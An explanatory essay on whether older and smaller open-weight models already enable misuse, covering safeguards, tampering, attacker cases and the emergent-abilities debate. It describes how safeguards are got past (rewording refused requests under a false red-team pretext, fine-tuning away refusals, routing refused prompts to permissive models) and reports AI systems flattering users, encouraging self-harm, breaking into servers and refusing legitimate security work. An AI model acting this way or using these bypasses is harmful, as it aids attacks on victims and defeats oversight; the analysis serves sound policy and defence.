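# Whether older and smaller open AI models already have hazardous capabilities

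## Open-weight models, their safeguards and what an attacker can choose from

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese company Moonshot AI and the French company Mistral release their flagship models this way. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed-weight, which means the models stay on the companies' own servers and customers use them through an app or a programming interface (an API). Both kinds of model can help with harmful work, so most developers add safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from doing so. These safeguards might hold on a closed-weight model, but a determined user can remove most of them from an open-weight model, which also stays in circulation permanently.

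### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A language model is a fairly short program and a huge list of numbers. These numbers, called parameters or weights, determine how strongly each part of the input affects the output. A developer starts with random values and adjusts them over trillions of words of text until the model predicts text well. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that this training is the expensive part of making a model and that the weights hold its results. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights gets those results without paying for the training.

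Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples to adapt it to a particular job. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. Fine-tuning changes the weights slightly, costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost, and works in much the same way whatever the examples contain.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Outsiders can see and rebuild all of a piece of open-source software, which for an AI model would take the training data and code as well as the weights. Developers rarely release that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. The gap hardly matters for misuse, since an attacker doesn't need to rebuild the model from scratch. Licences don't matter much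 either, because they restrain only people who fear a lawsuit. Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K3 model obliges large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with the company (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That may work on businesses, but Özcan and colleagues point to the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's open-weight models, even though Meta's licence expressly forbade it.

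Developers still have decent reasons to publish model weights. Open-weight models tend to be cheaper, users can adapt them, and outside researchers can examine how they work. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, turned to open-weight models to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. It did so because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, though they conceded "real and distinct risks."

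The first of those risks is the loss of oversight. A company that hosts its own model can see what customers type, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. CBS News reports that when Anthropic found customers using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those customers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would not have seen what they were doing.

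A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model once it is published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for every user. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, because nobody who has a copy is obliged to replace it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that removing a model from the main download sites makes it harder to find, but nothing reliably stops people from using and sharing the copies they already have. The number of models available to an attacker therefore mostly grows with each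 new release, because developers can do little to withdraw earlier ones.

Many people pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model rather than download it themselves, and each host could in principle monitor its own traffic. But no single company sees all the traffic. Willison counted seven providers offering Kimi K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, on the day the weights came out. An attacker who dislikes one host's rules can try another or run the model on private hardware.

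### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around the service

Safeguards sit in two different places, and publication affects them differently.

Some safeguards are built into the model's weights. The most common is refusal training, in which people or other models rate a model's answers and further training makes it more likely to decline harmful requests. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, or try to make a trained model "unlearn" it. Anyone who downloads the model also gets whatever protection these methods provide.

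Other safeguards run outside the model, on the servers of whoever hosts it. A separate program, called a classifier, reads each request and answer and blocks those it judges harmful. Staff review suspicious accounts, and the company may check who its customers are. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers combine such measures with the trained ones, an approach called defence-in-depth. The reasoning is that every layer fails in some cases, but the layers rarely all fail in the same case. Publishing the weights removes the layers outside the model.

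Mistral's latest flagship, Mistral Large 4, has safeguards both in its weights and on the company's API. Mistral published the weights in October 2026. According to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), Mistral says that the model refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on average across three standard tests, the highest rate for any open model by its own count. That figure describes the weights as Mistral released them. In the same announcement, Mistral warned that the API's protections do not carry over automatically to people who host the model themselves, who have to supply their own. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small classifier for this purpose, which anyone can place in front of another model. It is useful to a business that wants to prevent harmful chatbot responses, but an attacker hosting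 the model won't switch it on.

That leaves the safeguards inside the weights, and someone who holds the weights can usually remove those too by changing the model's parameters, which is called tampering. Casper and colleagues write that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so anti-tampering research can at most make the work difficult. At present it is seldom difficult. Bengio and colleagues report that a small amount of further training defeats even "unlearning" methods, which researchers designed partly to resist tampering. Most attackers can simply use a model that someone else has already modified and shared. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A user who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its refusals without noticing.

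Filtering the training data is a partial exception. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold knowledge it still has, which is why tampering works so well. If the model never learned the material, there is much less to uncover. Bengio and colleagues and Casper and colleagues both cite evidence that filtering out whole scientific domains gives more durable protection, notably for knowledge related to biological risks. However, one attempt at filtering, on gpt-oss, was ineffective, and filtering does little against simple misbehaviour such as abusive text. It is also unclear how a developer could filter out skill at attacking computer systems while keeping skill at defending them, since both require much the same knowledge.

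Safeguards on hosted models can fail too. Bengio and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which attackers who had ten tries got a malicious instruction past a model's defences about half the time. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models, and researchers have used such services to weaken safeguards. A *defended model* is therefore one whose safeguards hold well enough that an attacker needs real effort to get past them, which is a matter of degree. Many closed models meet that description, and an open-weight model might one day if tamper-resistance improves a great deal.

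### Older models and smaller models

"Older" and "smaller" describe different properties of an open model, though people often use them interchangeably. A model's release date bears on how capable it is likely to be and how long copies have been spreading. Its size determines who can run it in private, because models with fewer parameters can run on modest hardware.

Kimi K3 is the clearest proof that open does not mean small. Moonshot AI published its weights in July 2026, and it has about 2.8 trillion parameters. To see what that demands, multiply by the space each parameter takes up. Moonshot stores most of them at 4 bits, a coarse format that saves memory at some cost in precision:

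2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The actual download is a little larger, at 1.56 terabytes according to Willison, presumably because the format stores scaling factors alongside the 4-bit numbers and some parts of the model are kept at higher precision. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for training, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes. A good graphics card for a home computer has perhaps 16 gigabytes of memory, about a hundredth of what K3 needs.

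The hardware needed to run a model depends on how many of its parameters are used at once as well as on its total size. K3, like most large recent models, is a "mixture of experts": most of the network is split into blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, together with some parts that are always on. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's data sheet, gives the number of parameters used for each token, called *active parameters*, as 104 billion, or just under 4% of the total. The active parameters determine how much computation the model needs. By the usual rule of thumb of two arithmetic operations per active parameter, K3 needs about 200 billion operations per token, and a model of the same size that used all its parameters every time would need about 27 times as many. K3 still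 needs enough memory for all its parameters, because the next token may use different experts and all of them have to be within reach.

How awkward Kimi K3 is to run depends on the purpose. Moonshot AI's launch page, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that data centres use for AI. That advice is for serving many customers efficiently. One person with one task could manage with fewer, but would still need to own or rent data-centre equipment.

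| Model | Weights published | Total parameters | Active parameters | Size or hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 959 GB download | Willison |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.56 TB download | Moonshot AI; Willison |
| Shieldstral | August 2026 | 3 billion | not given | one 16 GB graphics card | Mistral |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | four data-centre GPUs, in a compressed version | Stanciuc |

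Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, is more than a year old but very large. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, wondered on its release whether it was the largest open-weight model yet. It has about a third of K3's parameters, but its download is more than half the size of K3's because Moonshot stored each parameter at roughly 8 bits. Shieldstral is recent but fits on a single ordinary graphics card. Mistral Large 4 is between the two in size. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, which a small company could rent but a hobbyist would probably not buy. Within a single generation, Mistral offers its small Ministral models for laptops and its Large 3 for data-centre racks.

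A model can become an older one within months. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) dates K3's successor to 5 November 2026, little more than three months after K3 itself. K3 still needs the same hardware to run.

Parameter count is only a rough guide to a model's ability. Özcan and colleagues, who treat size as an imperfect proxy for capability, found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others. Training methods improve, so a small new model can beat a large old one at a narrow task. That is one reason to test models for each misuse separately instead of inferring the danger from their size or release date.

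### The attacker's options

Someone who wants help with a harmful project has four options. They can use a hosted model and try to get past its safeguards, risking a ban or a report to the authorities. They can tamper with a new open-weight model or find a copy that someone else has tampered with. They can settle for an older or smaller open-weight model, which is easier to run or has circulated for longer. Or they can use search engines, books, ordinary software and other people instead of a model.

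A *substitute model* is an available model without effective safeguards that an attacker could use in place of a defended one. New open-weight models are the strongest candidates, although they trail the best closed models by some months and the largest of them need expensive hardware. Older and smaller models are easier to run but less capable. If they are already capable enough for a particular misuse, safeguards on the newest models can do little to prevent the harm, however well they work, because the attacker can use an older or smaller model instead. Those safeguards are still a barrier to misuses that require more capability than the older and smaller models have.

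## The argument that an older open model is enough

Some security writers think attackers have already stopped needing the best models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that ordinary hacking no longer takes a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Mythos is a line of Anthropic models that the company keeps from the general public. Uren calls the attempt to keep dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle." His subject is hacking, but the same reasoning could apply to any misuse. It has four premises:

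1. A misuse needs only a certain level of ability from a model.
2. A substitute model already has that level.
3. Attackers can find the substitute and run it.
4. Ability above that level adds little harm.

If all four premises are true, defending the newest model prevents little of that misuse. Premise 1 refers to the misuse's *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which a model makes the misuse practical for a given kind of attacker. The argument has to be made separately for each misuse, because an open model that writes convincing scam emails might be useless for biology.

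### Three cases

Suppose we could score a model's ability to do harmful work from 0 to 100, and that the best substitute model scores 60 and the newest defended model scores 75. These scores and the thresholds for the three misuses below are invented.

| Threshold of the misuse | Substitute model (60) | Defended model (75) | What the safeguards prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | good enough | good enough | little, since attackers can use the substitute |
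| 68 | not good enough | good enough | potentially a lot, since only the defended model would work |
| 90 | not good enough | not good enough | nothing yet, since neither model would work |

The argument succeeds only for the misuse with a threshold of 20. For the misuse with a threshold of 68, an attacker who can't get past the defended model's safeguards has no other model to use. This protection lasts until an open-weight model also reaches 68. The *window* is the time between a defended model first reaching a capability and an open-weight model reaching it. For the misuse with a threshold of 90, the safeguards have nothing to prevent yet, but the developer's next model might score 92, and its safeguards would then have to work from the day of release.

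Which of these cases a misuse falls into can change as models improve. If a company publishes an open-weight model that scores 70, an open model is then enough for the misuse that requires a score of 68, as it already was for the one that requires 20. The change is permanent because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are published.

The threshold also depends on the attacker's skill. An expert who needs help with only one step might get by with a model that scores 50, while a novice attempting the same crime needs one that scores 68. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, found a similar gap in AI chat logs and coding sessions that attackers had left behind. Unskilled attackers built tools that technically worked but did little and were hard to improve, while skilled ones built effective attack platforms and automated the search for unknown software flaws. Safeguards on the newest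 models could therefore still hold back novices after experts have moved to open models. Uren partly agrees, since he thinks open-weight models speed up expert hackers, but he doesn't think an attacker can simply ask one to run a fully automated campaign.

### Would an open model have done the same job?

The attacker in the case Uren relies on had very little skill. In June 2026 OALABS Research, a group of malware analysts, published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The attacker had broken into a server belonging to a friend of the group and was using it to attack other targets. The friend copied the attacker's files, which contained more than 1,000 sessions with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

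The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 for most of the work and GPT-5.2 for some of it. He left his CV on the compromised server, which revealed his name and that he lived in Addis Ababa. His prompts were often vague. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, a blog post on the case, quotes one that read "recon this." Claude did the rest, which included identifying possible weaknesses, writing the code to exploit them, and collecting the data. It also ranked the victims by how much ransom their data might fetch.

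Safeguards barely slowed him down. He said his requests were part of an authorised red-team exercise, a simulated attack that a company commissions to test its own defences. Across all those sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex one. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively and carried on.

Uren says this hacker could now get the same level of automation from Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs locally. An editor's note in the OALABS report makes a similar claim about Kimi. Both claims are plausible expert judgements, but neither Uren nor OALABS reports testing an open model on the same tasks. The hacker had no reason to look for a substitute, since the hosted models did nearly everything he asked. The case shows that a novice can do serious damage with models about a generation behind the frontier, but it doesn't show whether the open models of the time would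 have worked as well for him.

Uren cites an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a model released about two months after Opus 4.5. It found Kimi K2.5 competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. This weakness could matter a good deal for someone who left those steps to the model, but it would matter less where the flaw was already public, as were some of the flaws exploited in this case.

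In July 2026, a week after Kimi K3's release, a Semafor columnist took the opposite view to Uren, judging that Chinese open models did not yet seem capable enough to do much damage. In September, Anthropic undercut that judgement by publishing tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. According to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. On a separate set of 100 tasks, it took control of the target program in 4%, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to the model that the Addis Ababa hacker used, did not succeed at any of those 100 tasks.

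On that test, an open model scored higher than the hosted model that was enough for 14 breaches. This is good evidence for premise 2, but it has limits. Anthropic sells a competing product, and writing an exploit is only one part of breaking into a company. GLM-5.3 was a new and very capable release when Anthropic tested it, so its scores don't show that a model from 2024, or one that fits on a laptop, would have been enough.

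### Finding a substitute and running it

Open models already modified to stop refusing requests are easy to find. CBS News reports that searching Hugging Face for "abliterated", a label for these models, returns more than 8,000 models. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

Running a large model is harder than finding one, but an attacker can use someone else's hardware. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that finds AI models their owners have left open to the internet and uses them to plan break-ins. The owner pays for the computing, and the attacker stays anonymous and avoids account bans. In the summer of 2026, the tool's operators sent their full instructions to a decoy that the security company Symantec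 had set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests while Symantec monitored it, although most were scans and attempts to use stolen keys rather than attacks like this one.

This makes premise 3 easier to accept, but it also makes hosted models more attractive. A stolen key to a commercial service gives an attacker a stronger model for free, under someone else's name. The Addis Ababa hacker had taken over a software developer's Claude installation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes data thieves who used one stolen key for about three weeks. If hosted access costs an attacker nothing and the safeguards are easy to bypass with prompts, the attacker has little reason to use an open model.

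An attacker can also use an open-weight model without downloading it. Unit 42, the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese-speaking hacker who had set up Claude Code, Codex and several Chinese models, and chose DeepSeek to run autonomous attacks. The hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own API, which required no special hardware. Unit 42 thinks the controls on the Western services probably led the hacker to choose the most permissive option. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign.

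### What people do after a refusal

The best test of the argument is what users do when a model with safeguards refuses. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases that led it to ban users over possible biological-weapons work. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. The cases are therefore evidence of how determined users respond to safeguards, not evidence of attempted attacks.

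Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered a virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent prompts Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The developer then wrote a test to make sure sensitive prompts never reached Claude. Switching models was routine enough that the developer had automated it. However, Anthropic describes the alternatives only as more permissive, so they may not have been open-weight.

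Another case suggests that an older model can be a poor substitute for a stronger one. A researcher planning bird-flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers blocked high-risk biology on its stronger models, so the researcher did all of this work with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, older hosted models that were among its weakest. Anthropic estimates that they gave limited help, mostly clerical support with data analysis and study design, and much less than a more capable model would have given. If that is right, the safeguards reduced the help the researcher received, even though the work continued. But Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, and nobody compared the researcher's progress with and without a stronger model.

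The classifiers mostly did not block the work in the remaining three cases. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on the poxvirus family in about an hour. The user did not need a substitute because Anthropic had not designed the classifier to stop that kind of request.

Hackers also vary in how they respond to refusals. Cisco Talos describes a Spanish-speaking attacker who spent a long time trying to persuade a model to probe apps on the messaging service Telegram. The attacker then switched to an uncensored model and made fast progress, eventually copying a database with more than 1,300 users. In another set of logs, a model built the basic attack tool for someone who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, then started to refuse. The refusals were a nuisance to this person, who kept arguing with the model even though thousands of uncensored models were available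 to download.

### Why hosted misuse is easier to see

Most recorded misuse involves hosted models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) summarizes the Talos findings as hackers working with "mostly closed AI models." But misuse of hosted models is much more likely to be recorded, so the record can't support the conclusion that attackers prefer closed models or that open ones are a minor problem.

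Anthropic searches its customers' activity on a large scale. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, for violations of all kinds. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. No one could assemble a comparable dataset for models running on private machines.

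A small invented example shows how much this can distort the picture. Say 100 attackers use AI, half with hosted models and half with local ones. Investigators discover 40% of the hosted cases and 2% of the local ones:

hosted: 50 × 0.40 = 20 known cases

local: 50 × 0.02 = 1 known case

About 95% of the known cases would involve hosted models, although attackers had no preference at all.

The bias is weaker when investigators find the attacker's own files, since agent software can leave session logs whichever model it uses. Unit 42 found its hacker because the DeepSeek agent had accidentally published the hacker's whole working directory. OALABS also worked from files on a server, not from Anthropic's records. Even so, Talos collected its logs from machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which mostly connect to hosted models. Investigators with evidence only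 from the victim's side may be unable to tell which model was involved. OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* reports that the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 had this problem with Chinese state-affiliated groups, though it found DeepSeek's models popular among hackers.

Hosted providers sometimes see part of what people do with local models. One of the accounts that Anthropic banned for weapons work belonged to a China-based researcher who was building software to plan attacks on air defences and had connected it to a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic learned of that model only because the researcher also used Claude.

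A count of known cases is therefore very weak evidence of how many attackers use open models, though none of this shows that local misuse is common. The known cases also come mostly from a period when hosted safeguards were easy to get around, so we can't infer from them what the same people would do if those safeguards became much stronger.

### When extra ability still adds harm

Premise 4 is the most likely to fail. A substitute model may be good enough to help someone commit a crime once, while a better model lets the same person commit it faster, against more victims or with fewer failures. For this reason, Anthropic assesses uplift in its threat reports by speed, scale and depth. For some misuses, harm probably jumps once a model is good enough, while for others it keeps rising gradually as models improve.

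Reliability has a surprisingly large effect on long tasks. Take an attack with 20 steps that must all succeed. If a substitute model completes each step 95% of the time and a defended model 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, their chances of finishing are:

substitute: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

defended: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

Both models can carry out the attack, so both are above the threshold in the ordinary sense, but the defended model succeeds more than twice as often. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A thief willing to steal data from any vulnerable company can use the substitute on three similar targets and have a 74% chance of at least one success. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry, and who may be noticed after the first failure, can't make up the difference by trying other targets.

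Real cases show the scale that one operator or a small team can reach. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one person who used 12 AI agents to target organisations in 11 countries. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio running more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Claude conducted the automated conversations, while a small model from another company suggested replies for the paid human workers. Since a small model was good enough for suggesting replies, the studio might have been able to use one for the automated conversations too, though perhaps more users would have noticed that something was off.

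The Unit 42 case is harder to interpret. DeepSeek's autonomous attacks did not compromise any targets, whereas the same hacker, working manually, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. A stronger model might have found another way in, but Unit 42 attributes the failures to how the targets were set up and thinks the same attacks would have worked on systems with weaker settings.

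### What remains if the argument succeeds

Premises 2 and 3 cover only what attackers could do, but the conclusion is about what they will do. Suppose 100 people ask a model with safeguards for help with a crime, it refuses them all, and 70 switch to an open model. The safeguards have then stopped 30 attempts at AI-assisted crime, even though the open model was good enough for all 100 people. None of the cases above shows how many people switch. The logs contain many people who persisted, but someone who gives up after one refusal leaves little for an investigator to find.

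The existence of a capability also does not show that it causes harm. People may not want to use it, or they may have managed just as well without AI. *Marginal uplift* is the gain in an attacker's success from using a model, compared with the best tools available without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others have urged this comparison for open models. An open substitute for a defended model could pass the threshold for a misuse and still give very little marginal uplift, in which case neither model would make much difference.

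Hosted providers can learn from monitoring their own services, even where nearly everyone would switch to an open model if refused. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It could not see this work if those users moved to local models. Stricter refusals could therefore make some misuse harder to detect without reducing it.

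Restrictions on models also hinder defenders. OALABS ran into several policy violations while using Claude to build a tool for analysing the attacker's logs, which is absurd given that the attacker triggered so few. Its editor argues against adding more refusals that get in the way of legitimate security testing. Uren suggests that governments instead spend less effort on restricting models and more on securing the systems that attackers target. This is good advice wherever an open model is already enough, since better-secured systems are harder to break into whichever model the attacker uses.

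The advice doesn't apply to misuses with higher thresholds. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give this assurance about its current models. If the best open models are still only as capable as Claude was in 2025, this kind of research could belong in the middle case, where safeguards on the newest models do the most good. The argument also treats the set of open models as fixed. Some developers compare new releases with existing open models, but that comparison can only justify releasing a model that adds no new capability. In the invented example, releasing an open model that scores 70 would end the protection against the misuse at 68, even if the safeguards were doing little about the one at 20.

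## Whether misuse risk rises in steps or gradually with capability

The invented example in the previous section gave each misuse a sharp threshold, so a model scoring 68 was good enough and one scoring 67 was not. If real misuse works this way, developers can look for the dangerous level and put their strongest safeguards there. If risk instead rises a little with every improvement, no such level exists, and the open models already in circulation carry some of the same risk as newer ones. Both views have decent arguments behind them, and they conflict less than they seem to.

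### What a threshold depends on

A capability threshold is the lowest ability at which a model lets a given kind of attacker succeed at a given misuse with a given probability. Let P(θ, m, a) be the chance that an attacker of kind *a* succeeds at misuse *m* with a model of ability θ. For a chosen success rate *s*, the threshold is:

θ*(m, a, s) = the smallest θ for which P(θ, m, a) ≥ s

The threshold depends on the misuse and the attacker's skill, as the previous section explained. It also depends on the success rate the attacker needs, which people discuss less but which can move the threshold just as far. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are 4 to 6 times shorter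 than those they complete half the time. A model that completes hour-long tasks at a 50% success rate might manage only 10 to 15 minute tasks at 80%. A 50% success rate might be good enough for the thief in the previous section, but not for the spy.

This definition doesn't specify how the chance of success changes with capability. The chance could jump from almost zero to near certainty at θ*, or it could rise gradually and pass *s* along the way. Any misuse that gets easier with better models has a threshold in this sense, so the existence of a threshold doesn't show whether the risk rises in steps.

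### How a long task turns small gains into a jump

The main argument that risk rises in steps is that many harmful projects, like the 20-step attack in the previous section, fail unless every stage succeeds. If a project has *n* independent stages and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that they all succeed is pⁿ.

| Success at each stage | All 10 stages | All 32 stages |
|---|---|---|
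| 80% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing a model's hacking), has 32 steps. On a task of that length, raising the success rate at each step from 90% to 99% turns a very unlikely attack into a likely one. Someone who recorded only finished attacks would see a long run of failures followed by sudden success, even though the model had improved only modestly at each step.

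Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task a model can complete at a chosen success rate:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With *s* at 50%, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time can complete tasks of about 7 steps. At 99% per-step accuracy it can complete tasks of about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, nearly 700. When a model is already good at single steps, a small gain in accuracy lets it complete far longer tasks.

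They also tested how well models of different sizes handle long tasks. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and had the model keep a running total. The models were open-weight, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was getting the total right less than half the time, and smaller models generally failed sooner. A small open model can therefore look about as good as a larger one on a short test but be much worse at a long attack.

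The usefulness of AI coding agents may already have jumped in this way. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, argues that early coding agents made too many cascading errors to speed up experienced programmers, and that this changed within nine months in 2025 as the agents became more reliable. The post suggests that dangerous capabilities could appear in the same way. Its account of when the agents became useful is one person's impression, and measured success rates have risen less abruptly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best models completed under 5% of its hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025.

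### When the stages are not independent

The table overstates the difficulty of an attack if the attacker can retry. With one retry at each stage, an 80% chance becomes 96%, and the chance of completing 10 stages rises from 11% to 66%. This assumes that the attacker notices each failure and can try again without raising an alarm. It also assumes that the second attempt has the same 80% chance even after a first failure, which may not be true. A model that has failed at something once is fairly likely to fail again. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which the model succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

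Human help can matter more than retries because a person can do the steps the model does badly. In AISI's tests of plasmid design, a routine task in genetic engineering, models could look up the DNA sequences they needed but struggled to complete the design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. A trained biologist could correct that mistake, but a novice might not notice it.

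The compounding also mostly disappears if one stage is much harder than the others. If nine stages succeed 99% of the time and the tenth succeeds 20% of the time, the chance of completing all ten is about 18%. Raising the tenth stage's success rate to 60% raises that chance to about 55%. The overall chance rises almost in proportion to the model's success rate at the hardest stage, so it rises suddenly only if that rate does.

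Errors can also lead to more errors, which makes long tasks harder than the table suggests. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns and found that its accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers grew. Larger models still had this problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. Reasoning also let models do much longer tasks in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps of the task in one turn, whereas R1, the reasoning model built from it, completed more than 100. Both are open-weight models, released within a few weeks of each other. This is about the closest the evidence comes to showing a real step in capability, and it came from a new way of training and using a model rather than from a larger model.

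### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper listed dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and only Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, clearly did better.

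Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. If the answer to a sum has *L* digits and earns a point only when all of them are right, the score is roughly the success rate per digit raised to the power *L*, the same arithmetic as in the table above. This treats the digits as independent, which they conceded in a footnote is not really true. When they counted wrong digits instead, GPT-3's improvement became smooth. When they set many more questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

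Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that all-or-nothing scoring might disguise gradual gains, but thought it an incomplete explanation because jumps also appeared in tasks where the model only has to pick an answer. Later work has supported each side on different points:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models through training on two multiple-choice exams. Scores started to improve only once the model's general prediction error had fallen below a certain level, and this was still true under smooth scoring rules.
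- *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) compared 19 models on problems with several steps. Final answers improved suddenly with training compute. Yet the results of the weaker models accurately predicted how the stronger ones would do at every intermediate step, and the prediction failed only at the last. Accumulated errors would explain this.
- Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random starting point. Below a minimum size, none could handle longer numbers than they had seen in training. Above it, some runs learned to and others failed, with few in between, even under a smooth scoring rule. The share that learned rose gradually with size.
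- Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, saw something similar in the Pythia models, which have ten training runs at each size. Simple skills appeared abruptly and at unpredictable points in training, though earlier on average in larger models.

Some jumps in capability come from how models are scored, while others seem to be real changes inside a single model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as contested whether capabilities emerge suddenly.

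Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump offers little reassurance about misuse, because attackers often gain nothing from partial success. Software that almost breaks into a bank, for example, steals nothing. The finding is more useful as advice to testers, who can see a jump coming if they give credit for partial success but may get no warning if they record only complete attacks.

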